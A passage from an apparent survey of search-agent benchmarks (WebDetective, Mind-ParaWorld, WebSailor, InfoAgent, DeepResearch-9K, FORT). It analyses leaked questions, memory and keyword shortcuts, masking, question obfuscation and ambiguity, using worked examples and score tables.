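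The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are affected and accuracy on them falls by 15 points, the overall score falls by about half a point. That could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but it is far smaller than the fall of roughly 29 points on LiveBrowseComp.

Leaks may also come from sites other than Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. The excluded pages may have included ordinary sources as well as copies or discussions of the questions. The date filter also relied on information that some pages lack, so the result only roughly indicates how much these other leaks raise scores.

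### Memory, leaks and keyword matching

Similar doubts apply to the older multi-hop tests that developers still use for search agents. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) says that models can frequently answer questions labeled multi-hop from memory or in fewer steps than the label implies. Its evidence is individual cases, which show that such questions exist but not how common they are.

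One case is a HotpotQA question about a White House chief of staff, born in 1950, who took office when Elaine Duke became acting Secretary of Homeland Security. The agent planned three searches: to find Duke's start date, to find the chief of staff who took office then, and to check his year of birth. The first search returned a passage about Duke that also named John F. Kelly as the new chief of staff, and the agent answered immediately. It didn't need to remember Kelly or find a leaked copy of the question, because the question named Duke and searching for her name led to a page that combined the steps.

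You and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,305 questions, keeping a question only if a model could not answer it from memory and needed every supporting document. Correct answers to three-hop questions took about three steps on average, and correct answers to four-hop questions usually took between four and five. This suggests that agents rarely skipped steps, although they were told to plan their searches in advance, which may have discouraged skipping.

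Basing questions on recent facts doesn't prevent keyword shortcuts. In the LiveBrowseComp question about the film, an agent that recognizes the description of zero-based budgeting could search for a production company with "zero based" in its name and look through its films. The agent wouldn't need to know the film already, so the test without tools wouldn't detect this shortcut. The check of the first three pages of search results might also miss it, because it used the whole question or a simple rewording as the query rather than one well-chosen phrase.

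None of these studies measures separately how many points come from keyword matching. That would require giving the same agent two versions of each question, with the same facts and answer, worded so that only one contained a phrase that led directly to the answer. Memory would then help about equally with both. Deng and colleagues found that their solver's accuracy rose when they removed FORT's controls against shortcuts, but those controls target several kinds of shortcut at once.

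## WebDetective: questions without hints in a masked copy of Wikipedia

Questions about recent events still have to describe what the solver is looking for, and an agent can search for parts of the description. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 short questions that leave out the description, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" One search would normally answer that, so the benchmark uses a copy of Wikipedia that hides the direct answer but leaves a longer route to it.

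### Path hints and attribute hints

Song and colleagues argue that a question's wording can help the solver in two ways. A path hint states the steps to follow. Attribute hints, which the paper calls specification hints, list properties that together fit only one person, place or thing. The answer to all three questions below is the former Australian footballer Graham Cornes.

| Form | Question | What the wording gives the solver |
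|---|---|---|
| Path hint | "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" | A starting point and the order of the searches |
| Attribute hints | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Properties to search for and check |
| No hints | "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" | A starting point |

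The paper gives HotpotQA as an example of path hints and BrowseComp as an example of attribute hints. A path hint is not itself a shortcut, since an agent that looks up the brother, then his stepmother, then her husband has taken every step, but the agent doesn't have to work out which steps to take. Attribute hints don't specify the order of the steps and are more likely to create keyword shortcuts. "5AA" is what Deng and colleagues call an exposed constant, and two or three of the attributes may already be enough to identify Graham Cornes.

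Song and colleagues say that attribute hints turn a search into filtering, in which the agent gathers candidates and keeps the one that matches every hint. Filtering can still be hard, as the low early scores on BrowseComp show.

A useful experiment would be to give the same agent the same questions in all three forms, but the team tested only the form without hints. Their conclusion that current systems follow a given path well but fail to discover one therefore depends on comparisons with other benchmarks, which also differ in subjects and search tools.

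### Hiding names along a path

Removing the hints does not make a question harder on the open web. "The father of Kane Cornes" fits only one person, so an agent can answer the question from any page that names him as the father. Even if Kane Cornes's article left his father out, another page might mention them together.

The team therefore masked the copy of Wikipedia that the agent searches. Each question has a reference path, which in this case runs from Kane Cornes to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. Masking hides the names along the path so that the agent can find each one only through the page before it. If *v*₀ is the starting point and *v*ᵢ is the *i*th name after it, the rule is:

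*v*ᵢ is discoverable ⇔ the agent visits the page of *v*ᵢ₋₁

Kane's page names his brother, Chad, but not Graham. Chad's page names his stepmother, Nicole, and Nicole's page names her husband, Graham. The agent then has to infer that Graham is probably Kane's father. The evidence doesn't quite prove this, because brothers can have different fathers and a stepmother can remarry.

An agent that hasn't memorized relevant facts has to open three pages in order, no matter how it words its searches. The number of searches here depends almost entirely on what the pages leave out, whereas in the earlier choral society example it depended on both the clues and the pages.

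### Building the questions

Every WebDetective question began as a question that one Wikipedia article could answer. The team turned it into a longer one as follows:

1. They took a question about one article whose answer is the subject of another, and removed the direct link between the two.
2. A program looked for the shortest remaining path of links between the two articles. For each link, it kept the sentence containing it as evidence.
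3. A large Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, tried to answer the question with different amounts of evidence. It had to fail with no evidence, succeed with all the sentences, and fail again whenever one sentence was missing.
4. Two researchers read about 450 questions that had passed these tests and kept 200. They rejected chains with logical gaps, chains that did not bear on the question, and wording that gave away a step.

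The third step is needed because most paths between two articles have nothing to do with the question. Two relatives might also be connected through a university and a shared colleague, but that path would not help explain how they are related.

Testing each sentence in turn is stricter than MuSiQue's dependence test, which deleted only the connecting name. But all the automatic tests used one model, Qwen3-235B. A model that knows more about Australian football families might supply a missing fact that Qwen3-235B could not. The finished questions are also fairly short for a test of long searches. They average 2.85 steps, and 86% have two or three.

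### Whether a shortcut is a fault

A good searcher should take the easiest route. If a page directly states who Kane Cornes's father is, an agent asked that question should use the statement instead of reading about his brother's stepmother. Taking this shortcut is not a fault in the agent, but it can make the score misleading.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent for everyday questions might want a test in which shortcuts are about as common as in its own questions. A test full of shortcuts is much less useful for predicting how well the agent will do when no single page has the answer.

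WebDetective tries to avoid penalizing sensible behavior by not requiring the agent to follow the reference path. A correct answer always counts toward the main score, however the agent found it. The benchmark also measures whether the agent had enough knowledge to answer, and gives credit in three ways:

- The agent may combine pages with memory. If it never opened Kane's page, the researchers ask the model to complete "Kane Cornes has brother ___". A correct completion counts as if the agent had found that fact.
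- The agent may take another route. A language model reads only the pages that the agent visited, and if it can answer the question from them, the agent had enough knowledge.
- The agent may answer correctly without meeting either condition. It gets credit if it searched at least once and took no more steps than the reference path.

The "search score" is the share of questions that earn credit in any of these ways.

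One question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The reference path starts at the novel whose title the song adapts, continues to the single that had the song as a B-side, and ends at the album *Push Barman to Open Old Wounds*. An agent could instead go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in the band's discography. Song and colleagues accept this route. But if masking worked exactly as the rule above describes, the album's title would appear only through the single's page, not in the discography. Either the masking is looser than the rule, or the agent cannot use this route.

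The third kind of credit is meant for an agent that reads about Kane, finds Chad, and then remembers who Chad's father is. But an agent that already knows the answer could earn the same credit with a memory shortcut: it could search once for Kane Cornes, learn nothing from it and reply "Graham Cornes".

### Results for 25 models from 2025

The team tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question and a 32,000-token context. The table shows seven of them. All figures are percentages of the 200 questions.

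| Model | Had enough knowledge | Search score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| o3 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 72.5 | 72.0 | 21.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.0 | 23.5 | 24.0 |

With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.9 points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Qwen3-235B was also used to filter out questions it could answer from memory, which may have lowered its score. By definition, a model's search score can't be lower than its knowledge score, but Qwen3-235B's is slightly lower and DeepSeek-V3.1's is five points lower, so some of the published figures must be wrong.

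These models are all from 2025 and include none of the systems that led BrowseComp in October 2026. When Song and Liu presented the paper at ICLR in 2026, they still gave 56.0% as the best score. Newer models may do much better.

GPT-5 earned search credit on 80.0% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is combining evidence rather than finding it. The way they measure knowledge weakens this conclusion, because asking a model to name Kane Cornes's brother reveals that the brother matters, which is the kind of hint the question was designed to leave out. An agent that never thought of looking at the brother can still get credit for knowing who he is, so its wrong answer may come from failing to find the path rather than failing to combine facts it had gathered.

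A further test by the team partly supports this reading. When a model had enough knowledge but answered wrongly, they asked it the question again and gave it only the pages from the reference path that it had visited. If it still failed, they counted the case as forgetting, meaning that the model did not use facts it could supply when asked directly. If it succeeded, the rest of its search had probably distracted it. Forgetting was more common by about 10 points on average, but GPT-5 had more cases of distraction, so the team's conclusion fits that model better.

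The published rates also make it possible to work out how often a model was right with and without enough knowledge. For example, one of the paper's measures equals twice the number of correct answers given with enough knowledge, divided by the sum of the questions with enough knowledge and the questions attempted. Combining it with the other rates gives these counts:

| Model | Correct with enough knowledge | Correct without enough knowledge |
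|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 83 of 142 (58%) | 29 of 58 (50%) |
| GPT-5 | 88 of 158 (56%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 of 32 (34%) | 37 of 168 (22%) |

By the benchmark's measure, o3-Pro lacked some of the knowledge it needed for 58 questions, yet it answered 29 of them correctly. It may have remembered or guessed the answers, or found them by routes that the scoring missed. It gets credit in the search score for 14 of the 29. For the other 15, it must have taken more steps than the reference path or not searched at all.

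If only correct answers with enough knowledge counted, GPT-5 would move ahead of o3-Pro, with 44.0% to 41.5%. Masking stops an agent from finding a direct answer in the text, but the agent may already know the answer.

### Hard questions made from easy ones

The opposite worry is that WebDetective makes easy questions artificially hard. On the real Wikipedia, someone could answer any of its questions from a single article. A low score might mean that the agent can't find a path to the answer, or that it reasonably expected a footballer's article to name his father and gave up when the masked version didn't.

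The team's description of failed runs gives some evidence for both. Agents could not distinguish a name that the masking had hidden from one they had not yet looked for. Some repeated the same searches, and others stopped too early. This confusion comes partly from the test. In an ordinary encyclopedia, a fact missing from every page where it ought to be is probably not there at all, and a person would try another source.

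Other failures are harder to excuse. In one pattern, the agent learned that Chad was Kane's brother but would not open Chad's page, and it insisted that no more information existed even when prompted to continue. A relative's page is an obvious place to look for a missing parent, whether or not Wikipedia has been masked.

Real searches sometimes resemble the masked ones. If the parish register for the relevant year is lost, a local historian may have to work out who someone's father was from a brother's marriage record and a stepmother's will. But a real archive doesn't usually lose every mention of a name except the one at the end of a particular path. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents in the same masked collection than for estimating how often an agent would fail in a real archive.

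A test with people would help separate the two explanations, but Song and colleagues don't report one. The researchers who checked the questions had the evidence and the answer in front of them, so their work shows that the paths make sense but doesn't show that someone could find them. Another test would be to warn some agents that the collection has gaps and see how much their scores improve.

### A search engine that ignores broad queries

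A second controlled benchmark includes a test of this kind. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes the results. The benchmark for their system, Mind-ParaWorld, has 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people, companies and teams. Models can't have read about these events in training.

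Each question comes with a list of facts that together determine the answer. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gets more minutes of play from the players under 21 it signs directly from the other club during two future seasons. In the invented facts, Ethan Graham moves to Dortmund and plays 1,830 minutes, while Milos Petrovic moves to Manchester United and plays 540, so the answer is Dortmund.

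The simulated engine returns four news snippets for every query, but their content depends on how narrow the query is:

- If the query asks for one fact and that fact is on the list, at least one snippet states it.
- If the query asks for one fact that isn't on the list, the snippets give related background.
- If the query combines several subjects or asks for a comparison, the snippets contain only commentary and speculation.

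An agent that searches for the whole question therefore learns nothing useful, while one that searches for Ethan Graham's minutes at Dortmund gets the figure. Since a query can reveal at most one fact from the list, an agent that needs five facts must search at least five times. WebDetective also forces a longer search, but it changes the pages instead of the engine's response to a query.

This rule is less realistic than masking. Real search engines often handle a query with two club names well, and one page may contain several of the facts. The rule may also block a sensible first search. An agent that has never heard of Ethan Graham would search for transfers between the two clubs, but the engine might treat that as a combined query because it names both.

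Chen, Shen and colleagues tested how much the unfamiliar rule matters by comparing three settings. In the first, models received all the facts and only had to answer. In the second, they had to search but received instructions and examples showing how to write narrow queries. In the third, they had to search without this help. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | All facts supplied | Search with guidance | Search without guidance |
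|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4 | 19.1 | 7.4 |

Guidance more than doubled Tongyi DeepResearch's score, which means much of its difficulty came from not knowing how to use this engine. The guidance had less effect on MindWatcher, which the benchmark's developers built. All four models still scored far lower than when they had the facts.

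The models often stopped searching too soon. Even with guidance, Qwen3-32B made only 2.6 searches per question on average, but nearly two-thirds of the questions involve six or more facts. It can't have found most of the evidence at that rate.

The commercial models searched only without guidance. GPT-5 answered 33.2% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 18.4%. But GPT-5 found only 19.2% of the listed facts on average. On the hardest questions, which have at least 11 facts, it found 8.4% of the facts and answered 22.1% of the questions correctly. An agent may not need every fact, but these figures suggest that GPT-5 guessed some of the answers. Guessing is easy on questions like the one about the two clubs, where an agent that has found nothing can pick a club and be right about half the time.

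## WebSailor and its successors: rewording questions so that keywords stop working

Researchers can hide shortcuts by masking an encyclopedia or simulating a search engine. On the open web, question writers can't control the pages or the search engine, but they can change the wording. Many recent datasets for search agents therefore replace the names, dates and numbers in their questions with descriptions that are true but harder to search for, which researchers call obfuscation or fuzzing.

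### Facts from a graph, then blurred

In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) divide search questions into three levels. Level 1 questions need one simple search or none. Level 2 includes ordinary multi-hop questions, which may take many steps but have a clear order. Level 3 questions, the kind they wanted for training, combine several connected facts with vague wording, so the solver can't tell which fact to look up first.

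The team builds Level 3 questions from a graph, a network of people, places and things joined by the relations between them:

1. A program picks a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. It searches the web for information about that entity and extracts related ones.
3. It continues from one of the new entities or goes back to an earlier one. Going back creates overlapping connections instead of a single chain.
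4. When the graph is large enough, the team selects part of it and turns that part into a question and answer.
5. They blur the details. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes "someone with the initial 'F'", and a market share becomes "less than 1%".

One published question starts from an early Christian hymn whose writer died "around the mid-5th century". It asks for the name of a scientific chronology of past environmental conditions that ends in the year of the writer's death. The answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D." The question mentions neither tree rings nor the year 450, so an agent can't search for the title directly. But the agent may not need to identify the hymn, because "around the mid-5th century" is precise enough for a search for climate records that end in about 450, and the title contains the dates.

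Li and colleagues report that people could not solve questions like this one within two hours, and that OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, build a tree instead. They take the subject of a Wikipedia article as the root, extract facts from the article, and make some of the entities named in those facts into branches. Each branch can then have branches of its own. Every fact goes through three stages of blurring:

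- A generic description replaces each name, so "Albert Einstein" becomes "a famous physicist".
- Vaguer expressions replace numbers and dates, so "1992" becomes "early 1990s" and "42" becomes "around 40".
- A language model rephrases the fact without changing its meaning, which makes it less likely to match the source page word for word.

Blurred facts may be too vague to identify anything, so the team chooses carefully which ones to use. For each entity *v*, they look for the set of blurred facts *K* that solves

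min |*q*(*K*)|, provided that *v* ∉ *p*(*K*).

Here *q*(*K*) is the estimated set of entities that fit the facts, and *p*(*K*) is the set of candidates that a strong agent such as o3 finds from their surface clues. Making *q*(*K*) small keeps the description specific, and the condition rules out any description that lets a shallow search find the entity. These aims conflict because a more specific description usually gives the agent more to search for. The final question asks about a property of the root, such as a date or place, so the solver must find one more fact after identifying the root.

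Agents trained on these questions did well for their size at the time. The 32-billion-parameter WebSailor answered 10.5% of BrowseComp correctly, compared with 2.5% for WebDancer, an earlier agent of the same size. InfoAgent, with 14 billion parameters, reached 15.3%. But neither paper's main experiments leave out the blurring, so they don't show how much it contributed. Both papers test whether the agent should copy example searches before reinforcement learning, and InfoAgent also tests the search tool and the length of the example searches.

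Zhang and colleagues cite the number of tool calls o3 makes as evidence that their questions are difficult. It averages 20.3 per question, compared with 5.4 on ASearcher, another training set. But the two sets also differ in how they connect their facts, and a long search can still find the answer early, as OpenSeeker's did.

### Ways to blur a clue

Later datasets use more kinds of rewording. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), from a team at the phone maker OPPO, gives a language model five basic operations, which it can combine: blurring a time, blurring an entity, blurring a quantity, deleting a revealing detail, and replacing a specific concept with a more abstract one. The model works for up to five rounds, each time rewriting the one detail that reveals the most.

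*DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of blurring. The light level replaces a name with a synonym or a close description. The moderate level removes names, exact dates and specific locations for one or two key entities. The high level removes them throughout the question and places the descriptions inside one another.

*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Chinese medical questions. Its rules replace medical terms with symptoms or descriptions of a disease process, people with occupations or relationships, and places with descriptions of their function. The model first searches for background on each entity so that the description is accurate.

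Deng and colleagues use five strategies in FORT and choose among them based on the type of value and its role in the question. The table gives an example of each operation. Examples marked with an asterisk are invented.

| Operation | Before | After | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Founded in 1949 | Founded in the late 1940s | *Search More, Think Less* |
| Entity | Founded by Steve Jobs | Founded by a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with "S" | *Search More, Think Less* |
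| Quantity | Won the Nobel Prize twice | Won the Nobel Prize more than once | *Search More, Think Less* |
| Deletion* | A violinist from Ghent who kept 31 beehives | A violinist from Ghent | *Search More, Think Less* |
| Abstraction* | A suspension bridge | A river crossing | *Search More, Think Less* |
| Light level | Beijing | The capital of China | Wu and colleagues |
| Moderate level | A mathematician's name | The mathematician who won the first Fields Medal | Wu and colleagues |
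| High level | An exact date | The mid-Victorian age | Wu and colleagues |
| Medical term* | Scurvy | A disease that makes the gums bleed and wounds heal slowly | Lin and colleagues |
| Category generalization | International Monetary Fund | An international financial institution | Deng and colleagues |
| Range relaxation | 1863 | The second half of the nineteenth century | Deng and colleagues |
| Meta-attribute description | September 9 | A date whose month and day use the same number | Deng and colleagues |
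| Arithmetic encoding | 17,921 | A five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20 | Deng and colleagues |
| Contrastive exclusion | Canada | A country in North America that does not border Mexico | Deng and colleagues |

Some of these changes only hide a name, while others discard information. "The capital of China" still refers only to Beijing, and a language model can fill in the name without searching. "An international financial institution" could refer to many organizations. In the formal account, hiding a name changes which queries the solver can send at the start, while discarding information changes which candidates pass the test. If a distinctive clue loses only its name, it can still identify the answer by itself.

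The amount of information a rewording discards is easy to misjudge. "More than once" adds only the Red Cross, which has won three times, to the short list of winners of exactly two Nobel Prizes. The clue about September 9 leaves 12 possible dates, and the one about 1863 leaves 50 possible years. By a rough count, 700 five-digit primes have digits that sum to 20. The clue in the last row fits only Canada if North America means Canada, the United States and Mexico, but it fits nearly 20 countries if North America also includes Central America and the Caribbean.

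Even a description that looks exact can fit more than one person. "The mathematician who won the first Fields Medal" could be Lars Ahlfors or Jesse Douglas, who both received the medal in 1936.

Arithmetic encoding is unusual because it makes a clue almost useless for finding the answer but still useful for checking it. A search engine is very unlikely to match a page containing "17,921" to a query about prime numbers and digit sums. The solver has to find a candidate some other way and then do the arithmetic to check it.

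### One question, reworded step by step

An invented question shows what each operation does: "Which clockmaker, trained by Edwin Sorrel, built the town-hall clock in Lissenmouth in 1887, at the top of 214 steps, and called a clock 'a patient liar'?" The answer is Tomas Verrin.

Suppose a public register lists every town-hall clock with its maker, town and year, and 40 of the clocks date from the late 1880s. Five of those are in fishing ports. Two of the five are at the top of more than 200 steps, Verrin's (214) and Hugh Pask's (226). Verrin's teacher, Sorrel, built clocks for observatories, while Pask's teacher made ships' compasses.

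Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Search that stops working | Search that still works | Makers who fit every clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | The remark, which an article attributes to Verrin | 1 |
| Deletion: the remark goes | The remark | "Lissenmouth town hall clock" | 1 |
| Entity: "Lissenmouth" becomes "a fishing port", and "Edwin Sorrel" becomes "someone who built clocks for observatories" | The name of the town or the teacher | "Town hall clock 214 steps", which finds a page for visitors | 1 |
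| Quantity: "214 steps" becomes "more than 200 steps" | The number of steps | "Town hall clocks 1887", which finds nine clocks, one of them in a fishing port | 1 |
| Time: "1887" becomes "the late 1880s" | The exact year | Observatory clockmakers and the people they trained | 1 |
| Abstraction: "built clocks for observatories" becomes "made scientific instruments" | Observatory clockmakers | The register's 40 clocks from the late 1880s | 2 |
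| Arithmetic: "more than 200 steps" becomes "between 200 and 300 steps, a number whose digits add up to 7" | None that still worked | The register | 1 |
| Exclusion: "a fishing port" becomes "a port that has never had a naval base" | Lists of fishing ports | The register | 1 |

Each of the first four rewordings removes one direct route but leaves another. After the deletion, the solver can still search for the town. Once the town's name is gone, the solver can find the same clock by searching for the number of steps. Blurring only the most obvious clue may therefore change the shortcut without making the question much harder.

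The abstraction goes too far because Pask's teacher also made scientific instruments, so Pask now fits every clue. The arithmetic clue restores a single answer because the digits of 226 add up to 10. That clue is vaguer than the original "214 steps" but stricter than "more than 200 steps".

For the last row, suppose that 12 of the 40 clocks are in ports that have never had a naval base, and that only Verrin's has a suitable number of steps. The solver can take the 12 from the register and look up the steps for each, which could require a dozen more searches. The rewording makes the question longer to answer than the original, which took one search, but the solver can still skip the planned link from teacher to apprentice because it never has to find out who trained Verrin.

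Rewording a question also doesn't change which pages contain the facts. If one article about the Lissenmouth clock mentions the port, the decade, the steps and the teacher, a search engine that compares meanings might return it for a plain description of the clock, though an engine that only matches words would be less likely to.

### When several answers fit

If a blurred clue *c*′ is true of everything the original clue *c* is true of, then Ans({*c*}) ⊆ Ans({*c*′}). Blurring all the clues in this way gives Ans(*C*) ⊆ Ans(*C*′). The correct answer stays in the set, but the set may also gain other answers.

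Li and colleagues acknowledge that this happened. Before filtering, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 47.3% of their questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 38.9%, compared with 90.2% and 84.4% of WebDancer's training questions. The team read some of the questions and found that the low scores came partly from real difficulty and partly from questions with more than one possible answer, but they don't say how much each contributed.

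The team says the stated answer always satisfies the clues, but one of their published samples seems to contradict this. The answer should be a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the one given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris.

To check that a question can be solved, Zhang and colleagues have o3 attempt it several times, and they discard the question if every attempt fails. They introduced this test because blurring might have left some questions without a unique answer, but the test is weak at detecting that problem. If two answers fit a question equally well and o3 picks one at random, it would give the stated answer at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time, so they would usually keep the question. The test also removes sound questions that are too hard for o3.

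Another filter could favor ambiguous questions. For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues keep questions that their fine-tuned model answers correctly in one, two or three of four attempts, to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard. A question with two equally good answers would pass this filter 87.5% of the time if the model chose between them at random. Training would reward the agent for one valid answer and not the other, and the agent could not learn which one the writer had in mind.

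A better sign of ambiguity is a wrong answer that keeps recurring, which the EvoBrowseComp team screened for. Lin and colleagues also look for disagreement. Their model first reviews each rewritten question for at least five rounds, checking four things:

- whether the new wording is natural and accurate
- whether any revealing names or details remain
- whether a model might still answer from memory
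- whether the question still has only one answer

Several models then attempt the question repeatedly, and the team discards it if the answer is unclear. This check is particularly important in medicine, where many diseases share symptoms. A description such as "a disease that causes tiredness and joint pain" would need several other clues to identify a single disease. Agreement among models doesn't prove that a question has only one answer, because models trained on similar material may all overlook the same alternative.

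People find many ambiguous questions when they look for them. The BrowseComp-ZH team dropped 28% of the drafts that passed its difficulty check because they were ambiguous. Humans wrote those drafts, so the problem isn't confined to automatic rewording. Deng and colleagues audited 50 FORT drafts that an agent had initially failed to solve and found that 28% lacked a unique answer.

Ambiguous questions are hard to tell from difficult ones because agents can fail at both. Wu and colleagues put the 3,974 questions that their agent answered incorrectly into a set called DeepResearch-Hard and describe them as the most difficult in the dataset. Some may be faulty rather than difficult, with a second valid answer, a false clue or a wrong answer key. The quality checks that the paper describes cover how a question is built and presented, so the checks could miss these faults.

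Heavy blurring also produces questions that nobody would normally ask. The clock question now reads: "Which clockmaker, trained by someone who made scientific instruments, built a town-hall clock in the late 1880s in a port that has never had a naval base, at the top of between 200 and 300 steps, a number whose digits add up to 7?" People usually ask vague questions because they have forgotten something or never knew it. Someone might remember a harbor and a long climb, but probably not the sum of the digits in the number of steps. An agent could learn to solve such puzzles without becoming equally good at the vague questions people ask.

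### Guessing through the blur

Removing every name from a question does little to disguise it if the story is famous. The sample question that Wu and colleagues print from their highest level describes a lawgiver who confronted a monarch during the Exodus, a mountain where he received commandments on stone tablets, and a monastery at its foot where a 19th-century European scholar found one of the oldest surviving biblical manuscripts. It asks which library in a city "once divided during the Cold War" holds parts of the manuscript.

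In the printed trajectory, the agent works out before its first search that the clues suggest Moses and Mount Sinai. The search results mention St. Catherine's Monastery and the Codex Sinaiticus. The agent then supplies the scholar's name, Tischendorf, and searches for the places that hold his fragments. The results give Leipzig University Library, which is the stated answer.

The agent found the answer in two rounds of two queries each, although Wu and colleagues designed this level to require at least 15 searches. The printed trajectory may be shortened, but it shows how little the wording concealed. The question also still contains "Exodus" and "the Cold War", despite a rule against proper names.

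The last clue is false as well. Leipzig was in East Germany but was never divided. The agent accepted the city because it fitted the "divided" context. A more careful solver might have rejected the correct answer and looked for a library in Berlin. Most of the methods assume that a clue stays true when it is blurred, but whether it does depends on the rewriting model.

*WebSailor* and *QuarkMedSearch* try to limit guessing by choosing obscure subjects before blurring any details. *WebSailor* starts from rare Wikidata entities, and *QuarkMedSearch* from entities with few connections in a medical database, such as rare diseases and little-used drug targets. During construction, *QuarkMedSearch* also has a model attempt each question without tools. A second model then reads the first model's reasoning and answer to check whether it worked out the key entities from memory. This can detect recalled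 intermediate entities, which the answer-before-evidence rate misses.

*Search More, Think Less* uses a similar test to decide when to blur a description. A model without a search tool reads the description of an entity and tries to name it. If the model succeeds, a second prompt has a model rewrite the detail that identified the entity. If it fails, the description can stay as it is.

This check catches descriptions that a model can identify from memory, but not ones that a keyword search can identify. Suppose a description says that a village had 1,337 inhabitants in 1921. A model probably can't name the village from that, so the description passes, but a search for the two numbers might find it immediately. The method encourages such details, because its prompt for writing questions requires all the available numbers, dates, places and events. *InfoAgent* runs its corresponding check with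 an agent that can search, so it is more likely to catch this kind of shortcut.

### Why DeepResearch-9K still gave early answers

The seven-dataset comparison by Deng and colleagues seems to count against blurring. The correct answer appeared earliest in DeepResearch-9K, where the agent named it before seeing any evidence in more than a quarter of successful searches. But this doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the dataset's levels also differ in other ways. The results below are for the agent Tongyi DeepResearch, with 3,000 questions per level.

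| Level | Blurring | Planned route | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Facts about one entity, in one or two searches | 4.30 | 72.5% |
| 2 | Moderate | A chain through several entities | 10.74 | 71.3% |
| 3 | High | A chain of five or six entities | 20.23 | 23.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed between the first two levels, although the wording became vaguer and the number of searches more than doubled. It fell by almost 48 points at Level 3, where the chains were longer and each question was one dense paragraph. Either change could have caused the fall, as could a larger share of faulty questions.

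The early answers in the comparison may also come mostly from the less blurred questions. The hit times cover only successful searches, and Qwen3.5-397B solved 99 of the 200 sampled questions when Deng and colleagues used it as the agent. Only 712 of Tongyi DeepResearch's 5,026 correct answers were to heavily blurred (Level 3) questions. If the proportion was the same in the comparison, about 14 of the 99 successful searches were on such questions.

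The choice of starting entities is another likely cause. Wu and colleagues took them from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which are all based largely on Wikipedia. Models were probably trained on a lot of text about many of these entities, and may have been trained on the questions in those datasets too, an advantage that vague wording would not remove.

A test of wording should keep the subjects and planned routes the same. Deng and colleagues came closer to this when they left out only the blurring from FORT's construction. The average hit time fell from 16.1 rounds to 9.3, while the answer-before-evidence rate rose only from 12.7% to 14.8%. In that dataset, at least, blurring seems to have delayed the answer's appearance much more than it prevented guesses from memory.

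## FORT: building questions and repairing the ones with shortcuts

Blurring the wording does little to remove shortcuts from a question about a famous subject, or from one whose facts all come from the same page. In FORT, Deng and colleagues combine blurring with controls on the choice of subject, sources and clues. They then run a strong search agent on each draft question and rewrite those it solves too easily or fails to solve.

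### Choosing a subject and collecting facts

The program builds each question from a single entity, called the root. It favors obscure roots, which a model is less likely to have learned about in training, but enough must be written about each one to support a question. It also chooses roots from many subjects.

Next, the program looks for a cycle, a ring of connected facts that includes the root. Deng and colleagues collect these rings from Wikidata in advance. Suppose a composer and a poet taught at the same music school, and the poet wrote the words for the composer's opera. A solver can follow a chain of facts one link at a time, but if a question withholds every name in this ring, no single link is an obvious place to start. The solver has to find a composer and a poet who had both a school and an opera in common.

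The team drops rings that pass through hubs, entities with very many connections. A ring that passes through the United States, for example, would give little information about anyone in it. If a root has no suitable ring, the program starts from the root alone.

The program then expands the network by finding facts about one entity at a time and adding the other entities in those facts. It goes no more than four links from the root and adds at most 20 entities. The facts come from Wikidata, web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. The program avoids taking several facts from the same source, so that one page is less likely to cover several clues, but a page it never opened may still contain several of them.

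A checking step rejects facts that other evidence contradicts and facts about the wrong entity. For instance, "IIS" can mean a research institute or web server software, and a page about a television series may describe a different season. In a question with many clues, a careful solver may reject the correct answer because of one false clue, like the one about Leipzig in DeepResearch-9K.

### Clues that no single page states

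FORT also combines or analyses the facts it has collected to make new ones, which Deng and colleagues call derived facts. There are four kinds:

| Kind | What the program finds | The resulting clue |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence bridging | Two performers each gave a concert at a certain venue | The two performed at the same venue |
| Count aggregation | Three members of a film's cast have each won a certain award | The cast includes at least two winners of the award |
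| Numerical relation | The birth years of a scholar and the scholar's advisor | The advisor is a certain number of years older |
| Meta-fact extraction | The full lyrics of a song | A certain word appears in the lyrics at least three times |

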